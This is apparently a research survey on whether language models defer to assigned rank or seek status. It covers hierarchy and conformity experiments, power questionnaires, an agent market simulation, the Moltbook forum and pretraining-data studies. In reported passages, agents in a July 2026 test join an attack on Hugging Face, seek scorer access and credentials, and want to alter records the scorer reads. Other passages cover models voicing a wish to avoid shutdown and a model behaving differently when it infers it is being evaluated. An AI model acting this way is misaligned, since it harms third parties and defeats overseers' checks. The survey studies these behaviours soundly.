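The wording of the ranks gives a still simpler explanation. When Barkett described only credentials and expertise in a pilot study, the gap was 6 points and not statistically significant. The 35-point gap appeared after he assigned explicit roles and stated whose judgement took precedence. Barkett concludes that the models were responding mainly to instructions. Developers train models to follow instructions, which would include an instruction to give a partner's view more weight.

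Barkett's account of the mixed pairs is less convincing. Giving GPT-3.5-turbo the senior rank did not create a hierarchy, and both models deferred about three quarters of the time. He suggests that the models have some implicit sense of their relative ability, which an assigned rank cannot override. But the prompts printed in the thesis do not name the partner's model, so an instance had little evidence of its partner's ability except a number between 0 and 1. When the ranks were equal, the stronger model deferred to the weaker one almost as often as the reverse, which is hard to explain if it had detected that it was stronger.

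Two different models may disagree more often than two copies of the same model. If two copies disagree in 55% of trials and an instance moves in 80% of those, its deference rate is 0.55 × 0.8 = 44%. If two different models disagree in 95% of trials and respond in the same way, the rate is 76%. These invented figures come close to the real results without assuming that the models judge ability. GPT-3.5-turbo also seems to have ignored its rank, because its deference stayed between 74% and 78% whatever the prompt said. That alone could explain why the reversal failed. Pairing two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo as senior and junior would test this, but Barkett did not include that condition.

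Another experiment found that high rank makes a model harder to persuade. In *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), two agents discussed for 12 turns which of two pieces of writing was better. One agent was a member of the "General Public" and the other had one of nine titles, such as judge, mentor or specialist. Both agents ran on the same model, either GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1. As the discussion went on, the ordinary agent usually came to agree more with its titled partner's initial view.

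Choi and colleagues then took conversations between two ordinary agents and changed only the second agent's title. On one set of examples, two ordinary GPT-4o agents initially agreed 91% of the time. When the second agent had a title, initial agreement fell to between 54% and 74%. The title apparently made the second agent less willing to agree with the first. Some of the fall may reflect indecision, because GPT-4o often scored the two texts equally when it had a title. The fall was much smaller with DeepSeek R1, and on a second set of examples it disappeared.

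The effect also depended on the kind of title. With GPT-4o on the first set of examples, agreement rose by seven or eight points for mentors, leaders and experts, but by only two or three for a judge, foreman or manager. Titles that suggest skill and personal respect, which are close to prestige, therefore influenced the models more than titles of formal office. This is sensible when the task is to judge writing, but the pattern might reverse in a task that involved giving orders.

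Both studies suggest that when a developer calls one agent the team leader to keep a project organised, that agent may become less likely to accept a correction. This could happen even if the agent doesn't want the position.

### Principals and teachers, bishops and priests

Barkett's instances exchanged only numbers, but Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, studied full conversations of up to 15 turns. They gave six models roles from 14 unequal pairs, such as principal and teacher, bishop and priest, or head chef and sous-chef, with a short description of each character. Human judges saw a difference in status in 96.5% of a sample of these pairs.

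The researchers looked for four habits that psychologists have found in people. Leaders say "we" more and "I" less than their subordinates. Subordinates adapt their style to the person they are talking to. People are easier to persuade when the speaker has high status, and they are more willing to carry out a harmful request when it comes from an authority.

The persuasion conversations began with two turns from an existing set of dialogues, on subjects such as space exploration or school budgets. The persuader had the higher rank in some conversations and the lower rank in others. In the compliance conversations, one agent asked for something a model ought to refuse, such as a dirty joke. GPT-5 judged whether the other agent had been persuaded or had complied. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each result changed when the speaker had the higher rank. The pronoun results are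 shares of all the words spoken. For compliance, the speaker is the agent making the request.

| Model | "I", "me", "my" | "We", "us", "our" | Persuasion | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.06 | +0.16 | +6.1 | +2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.00 | −0.01 | +5.9 | +3.4 |
| Phi-3-Med | +0.01 | +0.04 | +6.4 | +2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.09 | +0.17 | +1.6 | +2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.66 | +0.72 | +3.7 | +3.7 |
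| GPT-5 | −0.38 | +0.56 | +2.5 | +2.2 |

The difference in pronoun use between ranks was clearest in the two GPT models. In GPT-4.1, "I", "me" and "my" made up 2.32% of the low-ranking character's words and 1.66% of the high-ranking character's. Qwen and Phi showed no difference.

To measure style matching, Vijjini and colleagues counted eight types of common word, including articles, prepositions and pronouns. For example, if pronouns make up 1% of the words when principals talk to each other and 4% when teachers do, a principal talking to a teacher matches the teacher's style when pronouns make up closer to 4% of the principal's words. Each matching type adds one point, so scores run from 0 to 8. The open models scored between 6 and 7.1 in both roles, and the GPT models scored about 4. Low-ranking characters scored slightly higher, by 0.7 at most, but none of the differences was statistically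 significant. Most of the models therefore adapted to their partner's style, and did so about equally in both ranks.

Rank had a small but consistent effect on persuasion. With GPT-5, a persuader succeeded in 15.7% of conversations when it held the lower rank and 18.2% when it held the higher one, or about one extra success in every 40 attempts. The listener may have responded to the rank itself, or the persuader may have argued more firmly when given a senior title, since only its opening was fixed and the model wrote the rest of its lines. Keeping all the persuader's words the same, as Choi and colleagues did with their relabelled conversations, would separate the two explanations.

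Compliance rose by between 2.0 and 3.7 percentage points when the request came from a superior. The absolute rates were low: GPT-5 complied with 5.2% of requests from a subordinate and 7.4% from a superior. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's verdicts on persuasion and compliance in only about 80% of the cases they checked. An error rate that high is worrying when the gaps are only two or three points. Random mistakes would tend to shrink a gap, but GPT-5's mistakes may not have been random. It could see how the characters spoke, and it might have judged the same reply more compliant when it was addressed to a boss.

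### Larger models and instructions to ignore rank

Vijjini and colleagues found that rank affected larger models less in persuasion and compliance, but not in pronoun use or style matching. The persuasion gap fell from 6.1 points in a small Llama model to 1.6 in a large one, from 4.7 to 1.8 in Qwen, and from 4.1 to 3.3 in Mistral.

The Llama result depends on which of the paper's figures is correct. In the main results, the large model succeeds 18.5% of the time as a high-ranking persuader, but a breakdown by stage of conversation gives 20.9% to 22.5%. Those higher rates would make the gap more than 5 points at every stage and nearly remove the advantage of size. The Qwen figures also differ between tables, with the small model's persuasion gap given as 5.9 in one and 4.7 in another. A trend towards weaker effects in larger models is plausible, but these numbers don't show how strong it is.

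The researchers also asked the models to show no authority bias. GPT-5's persuasion gap then shrank from 2.5 percentage points to 0.2, but persuasion almost stopped. Low-ranking persuaders succeeded 1.6% of the time and high-ranking ones 1.8%, so high-ranking persuaders were still about an eighth more likely to succeed, compared with a sixth before. The instruction seems to have made GPT-5 hard for anyone to persuade, rather than teaching it to judge arguments without regard to rank. The smaller open models changed much less.

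### Did these habits come from pre-training?

If deference to rank comes from pre-training, it is evidence that a social habit can pass from human writing into a model. Vijjini and colleagues infer that the persuasion and compliance effects come mainly from pre-training and the context of the conversation. They base this on a comparison of two stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation, which usually comes later, it learns to favour the answer in each pair that people or another model preferred.

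The second stage made little difference. In Mistral 7B, the persuasion gap was 3.4 points after fine-tuning and 3.8 after preference training, while the compliance gap went from 3.6 to 3.4. In OLMo 32B, the persuasion gap went from 2.7 to 2.9 and the compliance gap from 1.4 to 0.6. None of these changes was statistically significant.

These results suggest that preference training did not create the effects, but they cannot show that the effects existed before fine-tuning, because every model compared had already been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning teaches a model to follow instructions, including instructions to be a teacher who reports to a principal, and the example answers it uses may also contain plenty of deference. Separating the influence of fine-tuning from that of pretraining would have required measuring the same gaps in base models, for example in how they continue a transcript of a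 principal talking to a teacher.

The pronoun results, however, give some reason not to assume that every human-looking habit in a finished model came straight from pre-training. After fine-tuning, OLMo's high-ranking characters said "I" slightly more than its low-ranking ones. After preference training, they said it slightly less, as human leaders do. These differences are less than a tenth of a percentage point.

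### Agreement without rank

Models also give way to partners who have no rank, so some of their apparent respect for rank may be a general tendency to agree. Most experiments on this tendency follow the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people to match the length of a line after several actors had confidently chosen the wrong one. People went along with the actors about a third of the time.

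*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on line judgements, school science and logic problems. Each model saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The models switched from their own answer to the group's 13.3% of the time. This rate rose to 19.6% when the other participants were described as "safety-aligned", a credential that might earn them some prestige, and fell to 6.2% when they lacked the credential.

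A label with no connection to merit had an effect of similar size. When Soffer and colleagues told a model that it belonged to Group Blue, it followed a unanimous Group Green 4.2% of the time and a Group Blue majority 16.4% of the time. The models were therefore sensitive to social labels in general, and a title such as "senior expert" may influence them partly because it is a social label. People react far more strongly to group labels. In the 1990 experiment on which the study was based, conformity was 32% without group labels, 58% with a majority from the person's own group and 8% with a majority from another group.

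Asking the models to reason before answering reduced conformity to unlabelled participants from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of group membership. Barkett allowed his models only ten tokens for a rating, too few to reason first, so the hierarchy he found might be weaker in models that do.

Nobody appears to have repeated Barkett's experiment or that of Vijjini and colleagues on the newest models, but there is recent evidence on conformity. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times, which showed how often it chose each word on its own. It then chose between words after being told that other participants had all picked the one it had chosen less often.

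With ten other participants, the models chose the group's word 49 percentage points more often when it was a word they sometimes wrote themselves. The increase was 30 points for a word they had never written but that was close in meaning to their favourite, and zero for a word with a distant meaning. For words the models already used, the increase was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Current models are therefore still easy to sway between answers they find plausible. A film review can also have more than one plausible rating, such as 0.6 or 0.7. An experiment on rank that used only questions with one obvious answer might find almost no deference.

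Psychologists try to distinguish conforming because the group may know better from conforming to win its approval. The second motive is closer to status-seeking, and it should matter more when others are watching. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, found that four of six models tended to conform more when votes were public. Models also conformed more to a particular speaker when the researchers gave that speaker the attributes of an influential person. Of all the results from these experiments, the effect of public voting comes closest to showing a concern for what others think. But human writing describes many people who keep quiet in public meetings, and a model could reproduce that pattern without valuing approval. Conforming also seems an unlikely way to seek a higher rank than the rest of the group.

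In some studies, the instructions encourage the conformity being measured. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), between 55% and 65% of agents conformed in groups of 10 to 40, but the dissenting agents' instructions included the goal of "fitting in". Agents can also converge without such an instruction. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that, in research led by Giordano De Marzo at the University of Konstanz, groups of agents reached a consensus by adopting whichever opinion was popular. A group can coordinate this way without a leader.

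### Deferring to rank and wanting it

The experiments with titles and roles show the second of the four levels, playing a ranked part on request. In each one, the researchers decided who was senior and told the models. Even when nobody instructed the junior to defer, a model that had learned how trainees and teachers usually behave had enough information to play either part. The experiments show that models can do this with some subtlety, including in their choice of pronouns, but not that a model without an assigned rank would seek one.

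Deference is also a poor measure of ambition. A junior officer who agrees with everything the colonel says may be hoping for promotion, may respect the colonel's judgement or may want to keep the meeting short, and an officer who argues back could be equally ambitious. These experiments show that models can identify what earns respect (*R*) and act on it, but they provide almost no evidence of how much weight a model gives to being respected (*w*).

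High-ranking agents may hold firm for reasons other than a desire for status, although people with power often dislike backing down. Barkett's senior agent had been told that it was the expert, which is a good reason to keep its rating, and it would have kept its title even if it had changed the rating. The junior agent's rank was also fixed. When neither agent can gain or lose a position, a model that cares about rank and one that does not could behave in exactly the same way.

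## Whether models seek rank when nobody assigns it

A model assigned a low rank with no chance of promotion has little opportunity to show ambition, so researchers have also studied models in settings where nobody tells them their rank. They have asked models about power, given simulated people money to spend on luxury goods, and observed agents on forums where any of them can build a reputation.

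### What models say about power

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues used a language model to write 154 sets of test questions for other models, some about the desire for power and wealth. Larger models expressed more desire to acquire resources and keep their existing goals, and training on human feedback made models express a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. Those models are long out of date, and the tests recorded only which answer a model picked.

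More recent models mostly reject dominance on questionnaires. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. They tested the models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, in April 2026. One questionnaire measured social dominance orientation, and most models scored low on both of its parts, support for dominance and opposition to equality. Kimi-K2 scored highest. Dominance was among the traits on which the models differed most, so not every developer's training produces equally low scores.

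Social dominance orientation is a poor measure of personal ambition, however, because it reflects people's views on whether some groups in society should be above others, and a committed egalitarian can still badly want to be prime minister.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values is more relevant to the question, because his "power" value covers status and prestige as well as control over people and resources. *STONIC* (2026) compares four ways of measuring the ten values in models. Power came last in three of them and eighth in the other. Achievement, which Schwartz defines as personal success by the standards of one's society, came anywhere from fourth to last. Power's low position is therefore fairly consistent across methods, but almost any claim about models and achievement depends on the method.

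Shao and colleagues think the low dominance scores reflect the way developers train models to be helpful and safe. If so, base models should show more interest in power than their post-trained versions. *STONIC* compares 13 such pairs, using one of the four methods. The post-trained model scored higher on power in six pairs, and the median difference was close to zero (−0.0036). Post-training does not seem to have removed a strong preference for power. But this method seldom detected power in the models' answers, about a third as often as achievement, which left little room for a difference to appear.

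### Approved answers

A job applicant is unlikely to agree with the statement "I enjoy controlling others", even if it is true. Psychologists call this tendency to give approved answers social desirability bias. Language models probably have it too, because developers reward them in post-training for answers that people like.

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) examined how 50 models answered 45 questionnaires on subjects from personality to well-being. They used principal component analysis to find the single scale that accounts for as much as possible of the difference between models. This scale accounted for 47.1% of the variation in questionnaire scores. Models towards one end were more likely to agree with statements about inner experience, while models towards the other end were more likely to agree with statements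 that human raters considered socially desirable. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro were far apart on this scale, although the same company makes both.

A model's low dominance score could therefore come partly from a general way of answering questionnaires, though how large a part is uncertain. Six properties that the human raters judged, including inner experience and social desirability, together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how closely individual statements followed the scale.

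Shao and colleagues gave each model up to five attempts at every question. The models still failed to give a usable answer to 27% of the questions about emotional stability, compared with less than 4% of those about dominance. One possible reason is that a model treats a statement that some groups are inferior as a moral question with a correct answer, whereas a question about its moods has no obvious answer for a machine.

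Low scores on the questionnaire are only weak evidence against status-seeking, because a model that has learned to deny an interest in power would give the same answers as a model that has none. These results don't reveal a hidden wish for power either.

### Power in paired choices

The approved answer is harder to spot when a model has to compare two outcomes and most of the pairs have nothing to do with power. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this approach with 23 models. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which of two the model would prefer. Since a model's answers can vary, they treated the value it places on each outcome as a quantity that fluctuates around an average *μ* with variance *σ*². The probability that it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 is then

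*P*(1 over 2) = Φ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the first average is one unit higher and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the first outcome about 84% of the time. Fitting this formula to many choices gives every outcome a score.

Mazeika and colleagues also rated how much power each outcome would give an AI and correlated those ratings with the models' scores. They treated coercive power, which relies on physical force, separately from other kinds. Most models had a moderate preference for outcomes that gave an AI non-coercive power, and this preference was about as strong in weak models as in capable ones. The preference against coercive power was generally stronger in more capable models, although a few capable ones favoured it.

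The preference for non-coercive power is the closest these surveys come to a positive result, but a correlation does not show why models prefer these outcomes. An AI that people trusted to run a hospital would gain influence, but its patients might also recover faster, and a model could favour that outcome entirely for their sake. Models may also favour power as a means to something else, since Mazeika and colleagues found in another test that capable models valued intermediate states by where they were likely to lead.

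These choices also match how human writers usually judge tyrants and people who earn their influence, so a model could make them without wanting power for itself.

### From stated preferences to behaviour

Economists distinguish what people say they prefer from what their choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models and notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and socially desirable answers. The choices in *Utility Engineering* fall between the two, because the models had to choose but their choices had no consequences. Mazeika and colleagues did find some consistency when they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option that had scored highest in their paired choices more than 60% of the time.

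Stating a preference takes no effort, so in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would do better work for an outcome they preferred. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, and the resulting scores correctly predicted 94% of further choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant summaries and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The instructions described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in some cases and low in others. A panel of other models compared the entries written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

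The preferred outcome made no detectable difference. When ties are excluded, the entry written for that outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

Zhou and Ackerman also showed that the models could produce better work and that the judges could detect the difference. Urging a model to make an effort produced the better entry in 76.8% of comparisons, and calling it "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" did so in 61.2%. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the entry won only 40.5% of the time against one written with no sponsor. Unlike instructions and a flattering title, the model's own preferences did not change the quality of the work.

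This null result is a reason not to assume that a model's preferences are also its motives. It doesn't rule out a motive for rank, because the outcomes concerned religions, animals, countries and government policies, and none offered the model power or status. A preference might also affect what a model recommends or refuses more than how well it writes. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences showed in their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

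Models' measured preferences may also depend on how researchers measure them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models' choices shifted with the order of the options, how researchers asked, or the persona they assigned. A lasting tendency to pursue rank should not depend on the order of the options.

### Handbags, dolls and first dates

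Spending money is a better test than answering questions, because an agent that buys a handbag has less left for food. In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) set up a market for 50 agents, all running on Google's Gemma-3-27B. Each agent could buy food, gadgets, clothes and accessories in 25 rounds of trading over five simulated days. An agent with no food at the end of a day received a message that it was starving and sick.

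In one version of the experiment, every agent also went on a first date each evening, while a control group only traded. The simulation described one item of the partner's clothing or accessories, such as a Rolex watch, and the pair then talked for 80 turns. The agents remembered these conversations when they returned to the market.

Cross and colleagues repeated the experiment with invented brands, and in another variation stopped sellers from raising prices. The table shows how much of the agents' buying and bidding went to status goods.

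| Brands and setting | Share of purchases | Share of bids |
|---|---|---|
| Real brands, no dates | 21% | 12% |
| Real brands, dates | 35% | 31% |
| Real brands, dates, fixed prices | 48% | 45% |
| Invented brands, no dates | 18% | 19% |
| Invented brands, dates | 29% | 33% |

Dates clearly increased the demand for status goods, but agents without any social life still devoted about a fifth of their purchases to such goods. The experiment doesn't show that seeing the goods caused the increase, because agents on dates also discussed the items and reflected on the evening afterwards. Fashion came up in 86% of the dates, and hearing about an item without seeing it might have increased demand just as much.

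Cross and colleagues also reported a Veblen effect, in which people want a product more as its price rises. They found it for the Labubu, a real collectible doll that became a craze in 2025, too late for the model to have learned much about it. Its price elasticity of demand was +1.45, so a price 10% higher went with about 15% more demand. The elasticity was −3.08 for food and −6.64 for the better clothes and accessories as a group, so agents bought less of these as prices rose. Cross and colleagues extend the Veblen effect to invented goods in their abstract, but for those goods they report only shares of purchases and bids.

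Even for the doll, the high price probably did not create the demand. When prices could not rise, status goods made up 48% of purchases, up from 35%. Agents seem to have wanted certain goods because other agents had them, and their bids then pushed up the price. Higher prices discouraged buyers, as they do for ordinary goods. Chance may also have helped to produce the doll's result, since the doll was one of many products on sale and the result was significant at the 5% level.

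The invented brands are a better test of transmission, because no model could have read about people showing them off. But Cross and colleagues gave them prices and descriptions like those of real luxury goods, and names such as "Serrurier Juliette Handbag". A model that has read about French fashion can guess that such a bag is meant to show status. Even among agents that went on no dates, invented status goods attracted 19% of bids, more than the real brands did. The experiment shows that a model can apply what it has learned about luxury to a new product, though perhaps not to a kind of product unlike anything in its training text.

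### A motive or a good imitation of people

The researchers didn't tell these agents to seek status, but they gave each one the persona of a Los Angeles resident, with a background, memories and a bank balance that ranged from about $500 to more than $100,000. Before acting, each agent answered three questions, the last of which was "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" An agent that answers well will buy what such a person would buy, so the results fit the second of the four levels, playing a part on request.

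Another experiment supports this reading. Agents chose a colour for a social media banner, a choice with no practical use. More than 70% of agents with personas from Kerala in India picked green, even without any dates, while those with personas from Los Angeles chose a wide range of colours. Both groups ran on the same model, so the difference in taste came from the personas.

In the earlier notation, the dates taught agents which goods earned admiration (*R*), while the personas probably gave them the wish for admiration (*w*). Cross and colleagues showed that *R* was easy to change. After five days they added "influencers", agents instructed to call mainstream luxury goods inauthentic and to praise either streetwear or "hipster" items. Demand rose sharply for whichever style the influencers praised, and in one run a vintage film camera sold for between $3,150 and $6,100. The Chanel handbag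 kept a high price despite the criticism.

Other forms of display increased too. In separate simulations with no market, agents that went on dates shared videos expressing moral outrage 42% of the time, compared with 29% for agents that did not date. The dating agents also chose a large public donation to charity 35% of the time, compared with 26% for the others.

Cross and colleagues would question the contrast between a motive and an imitation, because in their theory people also seek status by completing familiar patterns. People learn what someone like them does in a given situation and do it, and eventually it becomes a habit that can persist in private. If so, a model that completes the same patterns may be closer to human status-seeking than the word "imitation" suggests.

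But while a person may keep the same habit at the office and the tennis club, these agents' habits came with a persona, which a researcher can replace by writing a new paragraph. Testing whether Gemma itself has any such tendency would require running the market without human personas, and preferably with goods that no human would want.

The simulation also shows why questionnaires can mislead. The agents often criticised consumerism on their dates, and one talked about "late-stage capitalism". Yet agents in the same condition bid more for luxury goods than those that never met anyone. A researcher who only surveyed their opinions might have concluded that they were indifferent to status.

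### Reputation on a forum for agents

Agents that people use for real work could also compete for standing on a site of their own. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026 for AI agents only. Many of its users work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding agents. On Moltbook they post, comment, vote and build up a reputation score called karma, which the home page used for a leaderboard. By 2 February the site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026).

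*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports that a steep hierarchy soon appeared, with a small minority of agents holding most of the followers. Karma and follower numbers correlated at 0.43, so either one accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. Posting more often did not bring more influence.

*Form Without Function* (2026) found that an author's karma better predicted whether a post would get any response than the post's length or the author's number of followers did. Of the posts by agents with more than 1,000 karma, 95.8% got a response. Posts by agents with negative karma also attracted attention, receiving 63 comments on average, well above the norm for the site.

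A hierarchy like this can form even if no agent wants to be at the top. Suppose each new follower chooses an account with a probability proportional to the number of followers it already has. An account with ten followers is then ten times as likely to gain the next one as an account with one, and small early differences will grow. So we can't conclude from the uneven distribution of followers on Moltbook that the top accounts were trying to gain rank.

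The agents' software explains another part of their behaviour. Many run a "heartbeat", a routine that regularly prompts them to carry out certain steps on the site. These steps included commenting but not upvoting. One post had more than 99,000 comments by the site's own count, but only two upvotes. The agents were mostly following a routine that people had written for them, rather than competing to be noticed.

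Owners can shape behaviour more directly. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks agents by betweenness, a measure of how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others in the network. The ninth agent on the list, KingMolt, was described in its profile as "The King of Moltbook". Another central agent's profile included the phrase "speedrunning Moltbook karma", meaning collecting it as fast as possible. Owners may have written these profiles or told the agents to go after karma, so what looks like status-seeking may not have started with the agents. The first and third agents on the list promoted the same culture magazine, probably because its publisher wanted an audience rather than because each agent independently chose to support it.

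A comparison with Reddit is also inconclusive. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) covers the first six months after each platform let users create their own communities. Moltbook, which copies Reddit's design, had a similar structure, but its agents were less likely than people to return each other's attention. Someone trying to rise on a social network usually cultivates allies, so this is slight evidence against widespread status-seeking. But it could equally mean that the agents did not remember whom they had spoken to.

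Researchers cannot tell from posts, votes and followers alone whether an agent is following its own tendencies or its owner's wishes. They would also need the instructions each agent received, or more cases like upvoting, where the standard routine left agents free to act or not. So far, Moltbook shows that agents can be very active in a status system, but it provides almost no evidence that they care about their rank in it.

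### Reading motives from agents' logs

Investigators can sometimes read agents' instructions and written reasoning as well as their public messages. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test began communicating on an unauthorised message board. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research and had the agents' reasoning for about 1,300 runs. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

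To find out why agents joined, the investigators had other AI agents read the reasoning of 100 of them and label every motive it expressed. They labelled 97 as wanting information about the automated scorer for their test, or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions to their tasks or records of earlier attempts. They also labelled 66 as interested in shared infrastructure or login credentials, 44 as exploring whatever they came across, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026), also describes learning how the scorer worked as the most common reason.

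No label mentioned rank, respect or leadership. The analysts created the labels from what they read, so they would probably have noticed if many agents had written about wanting to lead. They could easily have missed a rarer motive, and METR had no time to check their work in detail. The 100 agents are also not independent cases, because one unreleased OpenAI model was the main model in the attack, according to Greenblatt, who also says GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

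Leaders did emerge. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, many of them to agents that passed part of the work on to others. Its reasoning was about efficiency, for example that too many agents were duplicating work and that it should delegate and "not own everything". The board's founder, an agent with the same task but a smaller budget, had handed it the position. A founder obsessed with rank might have been less willing to do so, although this one's run was ending and it had little to lose.

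Other agents took risks for the group that could ruin their own results. Their reasoning suggests motives other than winning the group's esteem. Some wrote that they wanted to help their peers. Another calculated that its own chance of success was already close to zero, so the sacrifice made sense.

Agents may be more candid in this written reasoning than in answers to a questionnaire. Many wanted to alter the record of their actions, because they expected the scorer to read it, but showed no interest in altering the record of their thoughts. But a model's written reasoning can still leave out some of the causes of its behaviour. An agent that had learned from human text to take charge of disorganised groups might do so and write only about the work that needed doing.

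## Experiments that change what a model is trained on

A model that takes charge of a group might do so because of the human writing it was trained on, its post-training or its instructions, and watching it work won't show which. To test the effect of the writing, researchers train two models with the same design, the same amount of text and the same post-training, and vary only what some of the text says. If the models then differ by more than chance would produce, the change in the text caused the difference.

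The test situations have to differ from the training text, or a model could pass by repeating that text. Researchers also have to replace any text they remove, so they always measure the effect of one text against another. The main obstacle is the cost of pre-training a model from scratch, so most experiments use fine-tuning, which gives a finished model some extra training on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning shows what a text can do when the training concentrates on it, whereas writing about human ambition is normally mixed in with all the other training text.

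### Descriptions that a model goes on to match

Berglund and colleagues, in *Taken out of context* (2023), trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Researchers call this out-of-context learning because the model uses something it learned in training that the prompt does not mention.

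In 2025, Hua and colleagues similarly trained Llama Nemotron on documents about itself. The documents stated that it adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code expects) to Python code only during an evaluation. According to Marks and colleagues, the model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

These experiments show that a description can create a disposition without examples or rewards. Human writing contains many descriptions of what people want, such as that young lawyers want to become partners. But Berglund and Hua's documents differ from these descriptions because they named the assistant that the model would later play. Speaking German and labelling data are also habits of style, which the model can adopt without giving anything up.

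### More or less writing about AI

Training text also includes a great deal about AI in general, much of it about machines that deceive or overpower people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such writing by pre-training several models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens that included longer and higher-quality documents. For one model, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most writing about AI, about 9% of the web text. For others, they left the web text unfiltered and added synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the total.

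The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values instead of its developers' goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect spread to new situations.

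The table shows how often each model chose the bad action on the first set of questions. "At the end" means the synthetic documents appeared only in the last 1% of base-model training.

| Change to the training text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 41% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Badly behaved AI added at the end | 74% | 48% |
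| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 1% | 14% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. It also worked on the questions without matching documents, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Post-training used 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The gap between the unchanged model and the one trained throughout on text about well-behaved AI was 36 percentage points before post-training and 29 after it, so about four fifths of the effect remained.

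Bad examples had a less predictable effect. Spread throughout training, they raised the rate of bad choices by six points in the base model, but after post-training that model made fewer bad choices than the unchanged model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. When the bad examples came at the end of training, some of the harm remained after post-training. Writing about human ambition is more like the first case because it is present from the beginning of pre-training, so it could conceivably make ambition easier to remove later.

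The model that had read little about AI still chose the bad action 31% of the time. These remaining bad choices may not come from human writing, because a model that guessed would choose the bad action 50% of the time. Tice and colleagues think this model probably knew little about the considerations involved, and its answers to personality questions were also closer to guesses.

The personality questions included a measure of narcissism, the trait in the study closest to status-seeking. In base models, the documents about well-behaved AI lowered scores for manipulativeness (Machiavellianism) and psychopathy, but Tice and colleagues don't report the same for narcissism. Post-training removed most of the differences in all three traits. Broader traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, hardly varied between the base models. Training on documents about an AI in a crisis changed how a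 model answered questions about that kind of situation, but had little effect on the rest of its personality.

Each training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, so the researchers trained each version only once. A six-point difference could therefore be chance variation between runs, but a 36-point difference almost certainly isn't. The models were also too weak to act as agents, so the study measured which written options they chose, rather than what they would do with real access to power.

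### Stories about AI and stories about people

Tice and colleagues also rewrote public-domain stories to include kind AI characters, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn, and added about 880 million tokens of these stories late in training. The stories reduced bad choices much less than the documents about specific dilemmas did. Much of their text is plot and scenery, and a small model may learn little from a loyal companion character about how to design its successor.

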